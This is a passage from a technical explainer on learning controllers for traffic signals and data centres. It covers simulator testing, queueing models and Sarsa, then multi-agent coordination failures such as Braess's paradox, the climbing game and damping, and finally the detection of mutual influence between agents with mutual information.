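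The best evidence for the design is that the delay fell on the first day, when a learner that starts with nothing would normally do badly. But the old plans did not respond to traffic, and the new system had extra detectors, so any controller that responds to traffic might have produced some of the improvement without learning. All three days also used the same recorded demand with random variation, so the experiment did not include the kind of unforeseen day that motivated it.

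### When the simulator is wrong

If the simulator overrates a plan, Layer 1 can correct the mistake by measuring the actual delay and updating the rule's prediction. In the version of XCS that Hansmeier describes, a new rule's prediction is the average of its first few real rewards, so the simulator's estimate soon stops mattering. Meanwhile, the poor plan still delays drivers. If the overrated rule is the only one that matches, Layer 1 has nothing better to switch to. In Sommer's description, a search starts when a situation has no rule, so a situation with one bad rule might not start a new search.

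The system has no such remedy when the simulator underrates a plan. Layer 2 discards the plan, and because the system does not try plans at random on the street, the junction never uses it and no measurement reveals the mistake.

Prothmann's experiments are weak evidence on how much these errors matter, because they used the same traffic simulator, AIMSUN, as both Layer 2's test bed and the "real" junction. Layer 2 therefore had a more accurate model than it would have on a real street, which Prothmann acknowledges may have helped.

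Prothmann also ran a version in which Layer 2 used Webster's formula, a quick approximation that estimates delay from traffic flows and green times. This cruder model improved K7 by 13.7% to 14.9% over the three days, somewhat less than AIMSUN did. He thinks the gap more likely came from the AIMSUN version running more searches and storing more rules. At K3 the two versions did about equally well. A moderately inaccurate model thus did little harm in these tests, but traffic engineers have refined Webster's formula for decades, and other models could be much less accurate.

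The measurements can be wrong too. At the start of the morning peak, K3 did slightly worse than under its old plans. Traffic was rising steeply, and the average over ten cycles lagged behind it, so Layer 1 kept choosing plans for lighter traffic than the junction had.

### Predicting with a queueing model

IBM's researchers compared other ways of limiting harm in their data centre. Das, Tesauro and Walsh (2005), in *Model-Based and Model-Free Approaches to Autonomic Resource Allocation*, used a queueing model to calculate the values that the trading site's manager reported to the arbiter. The model treats each server as a queue with random arrivals. If λ requests arrive per second, *R* servers share them equally and the average response time is τ seconds, then each server can handle

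μ = 1/τ + λ/*R*

requests per second. The predicted response time with a different number of servers, *R′*, is

τ′ = 1/(μ − λ/*R′*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two servers share 100 requests a second and respond in 20 milliseconds on average. Each server receives 50 requests a second and has spare capacity for 1/0.02 = 50 more, so its capacity is 100. With three servers, the predicted response time is 1/(100 − 33.3) seconds, or 15 milliseconds, and with four it is about 13. With one server, demand would equal capacity and the queue would grow without limit, so the manager can rule out removing a server without trying it.

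The model also adapts, because the manager recalculates μ from new measurements in each allocation period and smooths the result to damp brief fluctuations. Das and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that such models predict a system's behaviour to within 20%, which is often good enough. They object that large data centres may need much more complex models, which most administrators are not qualified to build or choose. A simple model like this also assumes that the system has settled into a steady state, so it ignores the sluggish period after a server is reassigned.

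### Learning live on real servers

*Online Resource Allocation Using Decompositional Reinforcement Learning* (Tesauro, 2005) replaced the queueing model with a table that the trading site's manager learned while the servers were running. The table had 650 cells, one for each combination of about 130 demand bands and one to five servers. The manager updated a cell every 2.5 seconds.

Tesauro could not use Q-learning, because its update assumes that the learner will choose the best next action. In this system the arbiter chose, and it sometimes gave the trading site fewer servers to benefit another application. He therefore used Sarsa, a closely related method that replaces the value of the best next action with the value of the action actually taken next. In the earlier example, if the next action had a value of 5 instead of 12, the experience would be worth 8 + 0.6 × 5 = 11, and the estimate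 would rise from 10 to only 10.3.

Two measures made the learning faster. The table's initial values assumed that an application's value fell steadily as demand per server rose. The manager also partly corrected any cell that implied that more servers made things worse or that more demand made them better. To explore, the arbiter chose a random allocation 10% of the time.

With two applications and five servers, the learner did about as well as the queueing model over an overnight run of 30,000 updates, even though its score included all the losses from exploration. Both did much better than random allocation or the best fixed split. With a second trading site, the learner scored about 1% higher than the queueing model, but Das and colleagues do not claim that the difference is significant. The two methods usually made the same decisions at a given level of demand.

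Tesauro was surprised that random exploration did so little harm. The prototype was unusually well suited to it, though, because there were only a few ways to split five servers, a bad split lasted five seconds, and moving a server took almost no time with all the software already on every machine. Starting from a sensible guess also helped. In another run, the table started with random values and ended up with mostly similar estimates, but the initial decisions were extremely poor. Tesauro expected that a more complex system would need a safer way to explore.

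### Learning from another controller's records

A year later, *A Hybrid Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomic Resource Allocation* (Tesauro, Jong and colleagues, 2006) removed the trials from the live system altogether. A queueing model ran the data centre while the system recorded the demand, the allocations and the resulting revenue. The researchers then trained a neural network offline with the Sarsa rule, passing through these records 10,000 to 20,000 times. The trained network then replaced the model in calculating the values reported to the arbiter.

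A controller trained on an older controller's records can outperform it because the older one does not always choose the option that turns out best. The records contain good and bad decisions along with their results, so the new controller can learn a value for each option and pick the highest every time. In theory this guarantees an improvement if the values are accurate, but the guarantee does not cover neural networks trained this way. The network also has to extrapolate to allocations that the old controller rarely made. The experiments still produced better controllers without deliberate exploration.

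The tests used eight servers, two trading sites and a set of batch jobs. In "open" traffic, the rate of requests did not depend on how quickly the site responded. In "closed" traffic, a limited number of customers each waited for a reply before sending another request. In some tests, a reassigned server could not start work for 4.5 seconds, almost the whole five-second period between allocations. The table compares the learned controller with the best queueing model. The last two columns give the typical (root-mean-square) change in a trading site's number of servers from one allocation to the next.

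| Traffic | Switching delay | Revenue gain from learning | Change in servers, queueing model | Change in servers, learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | None | 10.0% | 0.578 | 0.464 |
| Open | 4.5 seconds | 16.4% | 0.581 | 0.269 |
| Closed | None | 11.9% | 0.654 | 0.486 |
| Closed | 4.5 seconds | 27.9% | 0.736 | 0.331 |

Without a delay, the gains were larger when the researchers started from weaker models, reaching 30.6% in open traffic and 20.1% in closed traffic.

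Part of the improvement came from correcting a bias in the queueing models. They overestimated how much adding or removing a server would affect response times, so the trading sites tended to get too many servers. After learning from the best model in open traffic, the new controller completed 12.7% more batch work, while the trading sites' response time rose by only 2.6%.

The rest came from avoiding unnecessary server moves. The network's inputs included the previous allocation, so it could learn that moving a server had a cost. In closed traffic with a switching delay, the queueing model sometimes switched one trading site back and forth between seven servers and one, losing revenue each time. The learned controller kept that site at five servers.

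Tesauro and colleagues concede that a more sophisticated queueing model could account for such effects, so the results do not show that learning beats modelling in general. The percentages also depend on how the contracts set payments and penalties. The trading sites could earn up to 50 or lose up to 150, and adding a constant to every payment would change the percentages without changing any decision, so it would not affect the fall in server moves.

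Tesauro, Das and colleagues (2007) followed up with *Managing Power Consumption and Performance of Computing Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, in which they trained controllers on a cluster of blade servers to balance speed against electricity use. These controllers outperformed hand-designed policies.

### Live systems in 2026

Recent work on live systems has mostly kept trial and error away from users, as the 2006 experiment did. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), companies that use reinforcement learning in production confine it to a narrow part of an established system. At Meta, for example, a learner tunes the parameters of an existing controller for advertising bids. The survey also describes training from logs and testing each new version on a small share of live traffic before a wider launch. The system records how likely it was to choose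 each logged action, so that training can correct for how often the old controller chose each one. *Learning to Score* (2026) similarly adjusts only the weights in a computer cluster's existing job scheduler.

*ARGOS* (2026) reports live trials of learned controllers that adjust services while many requests compete for resources. The researchers trained the controllers beforehand and froze them, so the controllers did not explore or update during the trials. They tested only two methods live, both based on neural networks, and left out tabular Q-learning because it had failed to beat a fixed setting at the midpoint in earlier controlled tests. They conclude that the trials support the feasibility of the approach on their test system but do not guarantee that the controllers will always meet service contracts.

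In Tesauro's 2005 experiment, the agent was still learning while it served live requests, so its score included the effects of its mistakes. The *ARGOS* live trials measured a controller that had finished learning. Freezing the controller protects users from experiments, but if conditions drift from those it trained on, it cannot adapt unless somebody retrains it. The failure of tabular Q-learning in *ARGOS* does not contradict Tesauro's success with a table, because he used a different update rule on a small problem with a good starting guess.

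### Choosing a method

The available data often determines which method to use. An operator with months of detailed records from a tolerable controller can train a better one offline, provided the old controller's recorded actions varied somewhat. A new system has no such records. If engineers understand how it works, they can start with a queueing model or a simulator and collect data while the system runs. If they don't, live learning may be the only option, and the table or set of rules should be as small as the problem allows.

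How much exploration the operator can allow depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Random trials are reasonable when a bad choice lasts five seconds and its effects then disappear, as in Tesauro's prototype. A bad choice at a road junction leaves a queue behind, so it makes sense to test new plans in a simulator first. If even one mistake would be unacceptable, any of these methods also needs hard limits.

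When conditions change within minutes, a queueing model, which needs only a few new measurements, or a store of tested rules works better, provided that the measurements keep up with the changes. A table adapts more slowly because the agent has to revisit many cells, and a controller trained offline does not adapt until it is next trained. Continued learning is better suited to slow drift, because a learner keeps correcting its estimates while a model's assumptions can gradually become false. If the objective changes, the queueing model is again the better choice, since Das and colleagues warn that a learner might have to start from scratch.

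## Why good local choices can make the whole system worse

A system can perform badly even when every agent in it learns which action best serves its own objective. This has three main causes. The agents' objectives may leave out the effects they have on one another. Agents that share an objective may settle on a poor combination of choices that none of them can improve alone. And when all the agents learn at once, each may be reacting to conditions that the others have already changed. An operator needs to know which cause is at work, because a remedy for one may not fix another. If the objectives leave out effects on other agents, slowing the agents down does not correct that. Better objectives also do not stop a hundred agents from making the same move at once.

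### Effects missing from the local objective

Niemann and Müller-Schloer illustrate the first cause with two neighbouring intersections, A and B. The signal at A has to decide whether to let traffic flow towards B, but its own measurements do not show whether B can handle that traffic.

Suppose signal A minimises its own queue, and in the next minute it can release either 15 cars towards B or 12 cars onto an empty road out of town (the numbers are invented). A releases the 15, because that leaves it with the shorter queue. If B is already receiving as many cars as it can clear, those 15 cars join B's queue and the total number waiting at the two junctions stays the same, whereas releasing the other 12 would have cut the total by 12. If B had room for all 15, releasing them would have been the right choice. A's best action for the two junctions together therefore depends on B's spare capacity,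 which A neither measures nor includes in its objective.

Measuring B's queue as well would help, but Niemann and Müller-Schloer note that some uncertainty remains unless the agents synchronise. B may change its signal plan while A's cars are on their way.

An operator can recognise this cause when an agent's own score improves while the system's score gets worse, and the gap persists after learning has settled. Gershenson, in *A General Methodology for Designing Self-Organizing Systems*, proposes a measure of such conflicts, which he calls friction. He scores each agent from 0 to 1 on how far it meets its goals, and scores the system in the same way. If a change by agent *i* alters its own score by Δσᵢ and the system's by Δσ, and there are *n* agents, the friction is

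φᵢ = (−Δσᵢ − (*n* − 1)Δσ) / *n*

If one of ten signals raises its own score by 0.2 while the system's score falls by 0.05, the friction is (−0.2 + 9 × 0.05) / 10 = 0.025. Positive friction indicates a conflict. But if the system's score fell by only 0.02, the friction would be −0.002. Gershenson interprets negative friction as a sign that agents are helping one another, although here the system did worse. Comparing the two changes directly is safer. He also warns that the measuring period matters, since a change can lower scores at first and raise them later.

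### Braess's paradox

When drivers choose routes without considering their effect on others, a new road can even make traffic worse. Dietrich Braess described this paradox in 1968, and Nagurney and Nagurney (2020) point out in *The Braess Paradox* that it occurs only where the users of a network choose independently and without cooperating.

In the standard example, 4,000 drivers travel from the same start to the same destination by a northern or a southern route. Each route has a wide road, which takes 45 minutes however many drivers use it, and a narrow road, which takes *T*/100 minutes when *T* drivers use it. The narrow road comes first on the northern route and last on the southern route. The drivers split evenly, so every trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

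The city then opens a shortcut from the middle of the northern route to the middle of the southern one. The shortcut takes no time to cross and lets drivers use both narrow roads and avoid both wide ones. The first driver to take it needs only about 20 + 20 = 40 minutes, and others follow. Once all 4,000 have switched, the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Nobody switches back, because a wide road takes 45 minutes instead of 40 and would lengthen the trip to 85. HEGL's *Braess’s Paradox as a Routing Problem*, from a mathematics lab at Heidelberg University, gives the full calculation. The drivers have reached an *equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice.

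Each driver's objective omits the delay they cause other drivers. A driver who leaves the northern route for the shortcut adds one car to the southern route's narrow road, which delays everyone already on it by 0.01 minutes. The first driver to do this saves 25 minutes and delays 2,000 others by a total of 20 minutes, so total travel time falls. But once 2,500 drivers are using each narrow road, the next to switch saves 20 minutes and delays the others by a total of 25 minutes, so total travel time rises.

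The saving balances the cost when 500 drivers use the shortcut. The average trip then takes 64.7 minutes, slightly less than before the shortcut opened. However, those 500 drivers need only 45 minutes while the others need 67.5, so more drivers keep switching to the shortcut. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, warn more generally that behaviour that helps the whole system when some agents adopt it can harm it when all of them do.

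The city's total travel time is the sum of the drivers' own travel times, so a designer cannot prevent the problem by making the global objective the sum of the local ones. Better learning would not help either, because the drivers have already found the fastest route available to them. The designer has to change what the agents optimise, for example by having neighbours share their costs or by rewarding each agent for its contribution to the whole, or else remove the harmful option. Closing the shortcut would bring every trip back to 65 minutes.

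A recent traffic simulation suggests that learning agents' effects on others depend heavily on their objectives. In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) let simulated human drivers choose the fastest routes through a city, then replaced a third of them with autonomous vehicles that used deep Q-learning, which replaces the Q-learning table with a neural network. They rewarded the vehicles for one selected behaviour at a time, and the effect on other road users varied greatly between behaviours.

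### A shared objective and a poor equilibrium

Giving every agent the global objective accounts for the effects that local objectives leave out, but the agents can still get stuck. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) demonstrates this with the "climbing game", in which agents A and B each choose one of three actions and both receive the same reward. In the simplest version, each agent is an *independent learner*, which learns from its own reward and treats the other agent as part of its surroundings.

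| | A picks a0 | A picks a1 | A picks a2 | B's average if A picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B picks b0 | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| B picks b1 | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 |
| B picks b2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |
| A's average if B picks at random | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 | |

The best result is 11, which the agents receive when they choose a0 and b0. But early in learning both agents choose almost at random, and the −30 penalties give a0 and b0 low average results against a random partner. The safe actions a2 and b2 have the best averages, so both agents turn to them and receive 5.

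From there the agents improve one at a time. While A keeps choosing a2, B learns that b1 brings 6. Once B has settled on b1, A learns that a1 brings 7. Neither agent can then raise the reward alone. If only one changes its action, the reward is at most 6, and to reach 11 both have to switch in the same round. If each agent explores in 10% of rounds by picking any of the three actions at random, they will try a0 and b0 together about once in 900 rounds. Almost every time B tries b0, A is still choosing a1 and the reward is −30, so B's estimate for b0 stays near −28.

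In *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) found that ordinary independent Q-learners reached the best result in only 16% of 500 trials of the climbing game.

The agents did far better in the "penalty game", in which two of the matching pairs of actions earn a reward of 10, a third earns 2, and mismatches earn nothing. They reached one of the two best results in every trial. They still succeeded in 97% of trials when certain mismatches carried a penalty of 100, although Claus and Boutilier had expected such a penalty to drive agents almost inevitably to the result worth 2. Agents can therefore sometimes avoid a poor equilibrium. But Matignon and colleagues had tuned how quickly exploration faded in each game, and they found that changing a single setting could make the agents fail.

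This happens partly because an ordinary learner averages good and bad rewards. An agent using *distributed Q-learning* raises its estimate after a better reward but ignores worse ones, which the method assumes came from its partner's exploration. These agents reached the reward of 11 in every trial of the climbing game. Matignon and colleagues then replaced the fixed reward of 7 with one of two amounts, chosen at random, that averaged 7. The success rate fell to 7% because these agents store the larger amount as if it were typical.

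*Hysteretic Q-learning* is a compromise that lowers estimates slowly rather than never lowering them. It succeeded in 82% of trials when only that one reward was random, but in none when all the rewards were. Rewards in live systems are usually noisy, so ignoring bad ones is risky. Another option is to let agents change their settings together.

An operator can suspect a poor equilibrium when local and global scores agree, performance is steady, and every trial change by a single agent makes performance worse. The best check is to restart simulated copies of the system from several settings. If some copies settle at better performance than others, the live system may be stuck at a poor equilibrium. Restarting would not help in the Braess network, because the drivers would end up with 80-minute journeys every time.

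### All agents learning at once

In another invented example, 100 agents each send a stream of work to one of two servers, and each agent chooses the server that had the lower load at the last shared measurement. Initially, 60 agents use the first server and 40 use the second. All 100 then choose the second server, and the loads become 0 and 100. After the next measurement, they all move to the first server, and the loads become 100 and 0. Each agent's choice is sensible given the last measurement, but that measurement is out of date once all the agents have acted on it.

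*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation system used after a concert. The system predicts the fastest route, so many drivers take it and congest it. Retraining the system on the new traffic does not solve the problem, because drivers also respond to the new predictions.

The problem also arises when agents change their behaviour gradually. An agent's Q-values combine rewards from many earlier rounds, when the other agents were behaving differently. Claus and Boutilier explain that this removes the usual guarantee that Q-learning will converge on correct values.

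Exploration makes the rewards harder still to interpret. If *n* agents each explore with probability ε, the probability that at least one of them is exploring in a given round is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

If each agent independently explores 10% of the time, the chance that at least one is exploring at any given step is 19% for two agents, 65% for ten and over 99% for fifty. Matignon and colleagues warn that an agent may treat a partner's random trial as a lasting change, adapt to it too quickly and so disturb the other agents in turn.

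In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yamaguchi (2025) trained Q-learning agents to reach a single goal on square grids and counted a test as successful only if every agent arrived. On small, sparsely occupied grids, the agents learned to coordinate and kept doing so. On larger grids, coordination repeatedly collapsed and recovered, and at high densities the agents jammed and did not recover. The number of agents alone does not explain the difference, since 16 agents on a 16 × 16 grid coordinated quickly, while 18 on a 24 × 24 grid went through repeated collapses.

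Yamaguchi attributes the cycles to drift in each agent's conditions as the others learn. However, this drift weakened in the jammed cases, so it cannot fully explain the failures. The agents also shared one neural network and one store of experience, which makes them less independent than the paper's title suggests. When Yamaguchi removed the identifiers that let the network treat agents differently, both the drift and the coordination disappeared.

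Simultaneous learning can also push agents out of a good equilibrium. Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) find in *The Price of Paranoia* that cooperation in coordination games collapses irreversibly once a partner's behaviour becomes noisy enough, even when cooperation has a much higher payoff. The climbing game has a threshold of this kind. Suppose the agents have reached 11, but A begins to stray from a0, picking a1 and a2 equally often. b0 remains B's best choice until A strays in about 39% of rounds. Above that, b2 has the higher average payoff. If B switches to b2, A gets nothing from a0 and 5 from a2, so A has no reason to return to a0. Ganguly and colleagues propose adjusting each learning step to how unpredictable the partner currently is, and they prove that this lets cooperation survive in a wider range of conditions in symmetric coordination games.

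In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) simulate human drivers alongside autonomous vehicles. They argue that vehicles learning their routes at the same time may destabilise traffic and lengthen human drivers' trips. Training the vehicles in a simulator first only partly protects against this, because nobody has an accurate model of how people choose routes. Central control can help the vehicles settle on routes, but travellers would have to disclose their destinations.

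### Damping and taking turns

One way to reduce the swings is *damping*, where each agent makes only part of the change that looks best, or makes it only some of the time. Suppose each agent on the fuller server moves with a probability of 10% each round. If the loads start at 60 and 40, about six agents move in the first round, and the loads become 54 and 46. After another round they are about 49 and 51, and after that they stay within about four of an even split on average.

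Damping makes the system slower to respond to large changes. If a fault pushes all 100 agents onto one server, a 10% rule takes about seven rounds to even out the loads, whereas a 50% rule takes one. But the 50% rule overcorrects the original split of 60 and 40, turning it into 30 and 70, then 65 and 35, and the loads keep swinging between roughly one-third and two-thirds of the agents. The ideal probability for a split of 60 and 40 is 10/60, which an agent can calculate only if it knows both loads and can rely on the others to follow the same rule.

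Staggered updates avoid this calculation. The agents take turns, and each checks the current loads before deciding. Ten agents leave the fuller server, which makes the loads equal, and the other agents stay where they are. However, if each turn takes a second, one pass through all the agents takes 100 seconds instead of one. The measurements must also be up to date, because agents that take turns but read old measurements will still overshoot.

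For learning agents, damping can mean a lower learning rate or exploration that fades over time. Claus and Boutilier prove that independent learners in repeated games with a shared reward will almost certainly reach an equilibrium if the agents keep trying every action, their exploration gradually fades, and their learning rates fall in a suitable way. The theorem does not guarantee a good equilibrium. Claus and Boutilier also doubt its practical value in complicated games, because fading exploration makes each further improvement take longer. At runtime, agents that have almost stopped exploring will also be slow to notice when demand changes or a server fails.

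Damping also doesn't fix missing costs or poor equilibria. If the Braess drivers switched routes a few at a time, they would still end up with 80-minute journeys. Kehrenberg and colleagues draw a related distinction for predictive models. A *stable* model is the best one for the conditions its own use creates, while an *optimal* model performs best overall when those effects are counted. Repeated retraining can often find a stable model, but finding an optimal one is usually much harder.

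Swings that continue while outside demand is steady suggest that agents are learning or reacting all at once, especially if the swings match the timing of the agents' updates. An operator can test this by freezing most of the agents for a while. If the swings shrink, the agents were probably reacting to one another. Long-term averages can hide the problem. In the server example, each server's load averages 50 while the actual load jumps between 0 and 100.

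Averages can hide other failures too. In *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire et al., 2026), two to ten Q-learning agents competed repeatedly for one large reward. An agent that reached it alone received the full amount, several that arrived together each received a small share, and if all the agents arrived at once, none received anything. Ideally, they would have taken turns. A standard measure of how fairly rewards were distributed often exceeded 0.9, close to its maximum, but the agents did worse than random agents on all six measures of turn-taking, by up to 92% on one. An operator should therefore look at the order of events as well as the totals, and compare the results with those of random choices.

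### When local optimisation is enough

Local optimisation works when agents do not affect one another. If the global objective is the sum of the local ones, and each local objective depends only on its own agent's choice, every agent can find its best setting alone, and together those settings are also the best for the system. The agents can learn at the same time because no agent's choice changes another's results.

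Agents that affect one another can also rely on local optimisation if two conditions hold. Whenever an agent improves its own score by changing its own choice, the global score must also improve, and the system must have no poor equilibria. If the number of possible configurations is finite, the estimates are accurate and the agents change one at a time, then every change improves the global score. The system can therefore never return to an earlier configuration and must eventually stop. Because it has no poor equilibria, it stops at a best configuration.

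The Braess network fails the first condition because drivers who shorten their own trips can increase the total travel time. The climbing game meets the first condition but fails the second because it has a poor equilibrium with a payoff of 7. The two servers meet both conditions if the global objective is to keep the loads even, but the agents still have to use damping or take turns.

A system can settle without meeting these conditions. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that an equilibrium always exists in congestion games, where an agent's payoff depends on how many others use the same resource. His proof uses a quantity that falls whenever one agent improves its own result. For a road network, it is the sum over all roads of the travel time with one driver, plus the time with two drivers, and so on up to the number actually using the road. When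 the Braess drivers move to the shortcut, this quantity falls from 220,020 to 160,040, while their total travel time rises from 260,000 to 320,000 minutes. The drivers eventually settle because every switch lowers this quantity, but the city cares about total travel time.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Matignon and colleagues' independent learners succeeded in every trial of the penalty game with the penalty set to zero, even though that game has a poor equilibrium worth 2. Claus and Boutilier found that independent learners coordinated within about 50 rounds in an even simpler game, where two matching pairs of actions earned a reward of 10 and mismatches earned nothing. Agents that observed each other's actions did only slightly better, because they still chose their own actions using much the same averages.

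Independent learning also needs far less memory. With seven agents and six actions each, independent learners store a total of 42 values per state, while a learner that keeps a value for every combination of actions stores 6⁷, or 279,936. The textbook-style overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends independent learning because it is simple and extends easily to more agents, and cites strong results in some cooperative and competitive tasks. It also warns that agents may coordinate poorly when their tasks are tightly coupled. The choice of method therefore depends on how strongly each agent's configuration affects the others' rewards.

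## Finding out which agents affect one another

Engineers know some influences in advance. For example, neighbouring traffic signals send cars to each other, and cameras with overlapping views film the same people. But devices join, leave and break down while a system is running, and some belong to other owners, so a list made at design time soon goes out of date. *A Mutual Influence Detection Algorithm for Systems with Local Performance Measurement* (Rudolph, Tomforde and colleagues, 2015) proposed that agents look for influences in their own experience. An agent records its rewards and its neighbours' configurations at the time, then tests whether the two are statistically related. If they are, the neighbour may have a *mutual influence* on the agent, meaning that the neighbour's configuration affects the agent's reward.

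The test examines one setting at a time, such as a camera's pan angle, because an agent can only respond to a neighbour if it has identified which of the neighbour's settings to monitor. The test also requires a separate reward for each agent. If all agents receive the same global reward, the test can only identify which of them affect that reward.

### Two robots and a box

The basic measure is *mutual information*, which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

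*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))]

Here *X* is the agent's reward, *Y* is a neighbour's setting, and the sum covers every combination of their values. The result is in bits, where one bit is the information gained from a fair coin toss. The result is zero only if the reward and the setting are independent.

Rudolph (2020), in *Mutual Influences in Self-adaptive and Autonomously Learning Systems*, works through an example with two robots and a heavy box. Each robot pushes or pulls at random with equal probability. The box moves forward only if both push, and each robot then receives a reward of 1. Otherwise both receive 0. From one robot's point of view, the probabilities are:

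| | Reward 1 | Reward 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner pushes | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Partner pulls | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

If the partner's action made no difference, a push and a reward of 1 would occur together with probability 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. They actually do so twice as often. The empty cell adds nothing to the sum, and the other three give

0.25 log₂(0.25/0.125) + 0.25 log₂(0.25/0.375) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.375) ≈ 0.31 bits.

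The partner's action therefore carries information about the reward. Since the partner acted at random, the robot can conclude that the partner influences it.

### Why the saw defeats the simple test

Now suppose the robots operate a two-man saw, which moves whenever one pushes and the other pulls. The robot pushes half the time and pulls half the time, so the saw moves half the time whichever action the partner takes. All four combinations of the partner's action and the reward have a probability of 0.25, as they would if the two were independent. The mutual information is therefore zero, even though in every round the partner's action decides whether the saw moves.

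The robot can detect the influence by separating the rounds by its own action. When it pushes, it receives a reward exactly when the partner pulls, so the mutual information between the partner's action and the reward is 2 × 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit. When it pulls, it receives a reward exactly when the partner pushes, which also gives one bit. The average over the robot's own actions, called the *conditional mutual information*, is therefore one bit. The simple test misses the influence because it mixes rounds in which the partner's push helps with an equal number in which it hurts.

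The effects do not cancel with the box, because the partner's push helps when the robot also pushes and makes no difference when the robot pulls. Some of the relationship can therefore still be detected when the rounds are mixed. Separating the rounds raises the figure from 0.31 bits to 0.5.

Rudolph's own calculation uses a more complicated saw, whose position determines who has to push. The simple test again gives zero. Separating the rounds by the robot's own action gives about 0.31 bits for each action, and he adds these to get 0.62, although the average is 0.31. Separating them by the saw's position as well would raise the average to 0.5 bits. So even an agent that accounts for its own action can underestimate an influence if it ignores another relevant circumstance.

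The simple test also wrongly gives zero in an example that does not involve saws. *Mutual Influences in Interwoven Systems and their detection* (Mumbuveetil Sasankan, 2018) repeats this example from the 2015 paper. In it, an agent's reward is 1 if its setting matches its neighbour's and 0.5 if it does not.

Real agents have to estimate the probabilities from experience. Rudolph, Tomforde and Hähner simulated both tasks 100 times in *On the Detection of Mutual Influences and Their Consideration in Reinforcement Learning Processes*, the preprint of a 2019 journal article. They compared the partner's measured influence with that of a fictitious robot whose random actions had no effect, because unrelated data can produce a small positive figure by chance. With the box, most of the statistical measures they tried ranked the real partner higher in every run after 40 steps. With the saw, the simple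 test did so in only 30% to 50% of runs, but when the robot took its own action into account, the ranking was almost always right after 30 steps.

### Settings that vary continuously

A robot that only pushes or pulls can count how often each combination occurs. A camera's pan angle can take any value, so the camera first has to sort the angles and rewards into ranges, or bins, and the choice of bins affects the result. The *maximal information coefficient* (MIC) searches for the bins that give the strongest relationship:

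MIC(*X*; *Y*) = max over *nₓnᵧ* < *B* of *I*(*X*; *Y*) / log₂ min(*nₓ*, *nᵧ*)

*nₓ* and *nᵧ* are the numbers of bins for the reward and the setting. Dividing by the largest mutual information possible with that many bins puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit *B* is usually *N*^0.6 for *N* samples, so 10,000 samples allow a grid of up to 251 cells. Without a limit, every sample could have its own bin, and unrelated data would appear strongly related. An exhaustive search would take too much computation, so the software uses a shortcut to find good bins.

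Simpler measures can miss relationships that the MIC finds. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation coefficient detects only straight-line trends. If a camera performed best when its neighbour pointed to the middle of its range, and equally badly when the neighbour pointed to either end, the correlation could be zero.

Cameras have the same problem as the saw, but with more settings to account for. To test the influence of a neighbour's pan angle, a camera may have to consider the neighbour's tilt and zoom and its own pan, tilt and zoom. Rudolph divides the range of each of these five settings in half, which gives 2⁵ = 32 groups. With 3,000 samples, each group has about 94 on average. Finer divisions would describe the settings more precisely but leave too few samples in each group.

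Without these divisions, the test can miss an influence. In one of the preprint's simulations, two cameras had overlapping views and a third stood apart. When targets came from one side, the simple test identified the overlapping camera. When targets surrounded the pair, it failed to detect the influence of the neighbour's pan angle in 2,000 steps, although the cameras had not moved. Dividing the samples into 32 groups made the influence detectable.

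### Influences that take time

A neighbour's action may take time to affect an agent. Rudolph gives the example of a car factory whose generator pollutes a river whenever there is too little sun for its solar panels. A fish farm downstream can switch on a filter, but running it all the time wastes electricity. To work out when the pollution will arrive, the farm can compare its current results with what the factory was doing one hour ago, two hours ago and so on, and take the time lag with the strongest relationship as the delay.

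Rudolph tested this on a simulated production line, where a workpiece took five time steps to travel from one workbench to another. The second workbench earned a reward if it chose the right tool for the workpiece. In 100 runs of 700 steps, he tested delays of zero to nine steps. At a delay of five steps, both the MIC and the Pearson correlation ranked the first workbench above a fictitious one in every run. At the other delays, they did so in about half the runs, which is no better than chance. A version of mutual information designed for continuous values failed even at five steps because the workbenches had only a few discrete settings, so the measure has to suit the type of setting.

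### Correlation without influence

When agents are learning, one agent's setting can correlate with another's reward without influencing it. Suppose agents A and B both alternate between settings 1 and 2, and A's reward depends only on its own setting, with 0.5 for setting 1 and 0.8 for setting 2. If they switch at the same time, B's setting predicts A's reward perfectly without affecting it.

A common cause can make two agents appear to affect one another when they don't. For example, two distant junctions might both use longer green times in the rush hour, when delays are longest everywhere. The first junction's delays would then rise with the second's green time, although no car travels between them.

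Random choices can rule out coincidence and common causes. If the second junction picks its green time at random, neither the rush hour nor the first junction's plan can have determined it, so any relationship that persists over enough samples must come from the second junction's influence. Agents that are still learning already make some random choices when they explore. Rudolph and colleagues note that two alternating agents will drift out of step if one occasionally fails to switch. Randomness in either agent is therefore enough to break a coincidental rhythm, but not to rule out a common cause. If only the first junction experimented, the second would still follow the rush hour. The agent whose influence is being tested has to choose the relevant setting at random, unless the agent doing the test can measure the common cause and group its samples by it.

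This weakens one of the method's attractions, which is that its designers intended it to work alongside older devices that do not learn or cooperate. A device that never changes its settings provides no evidence about the influence of those settings, and one that changes them on a fixed schedule provides ambiguous evidence.

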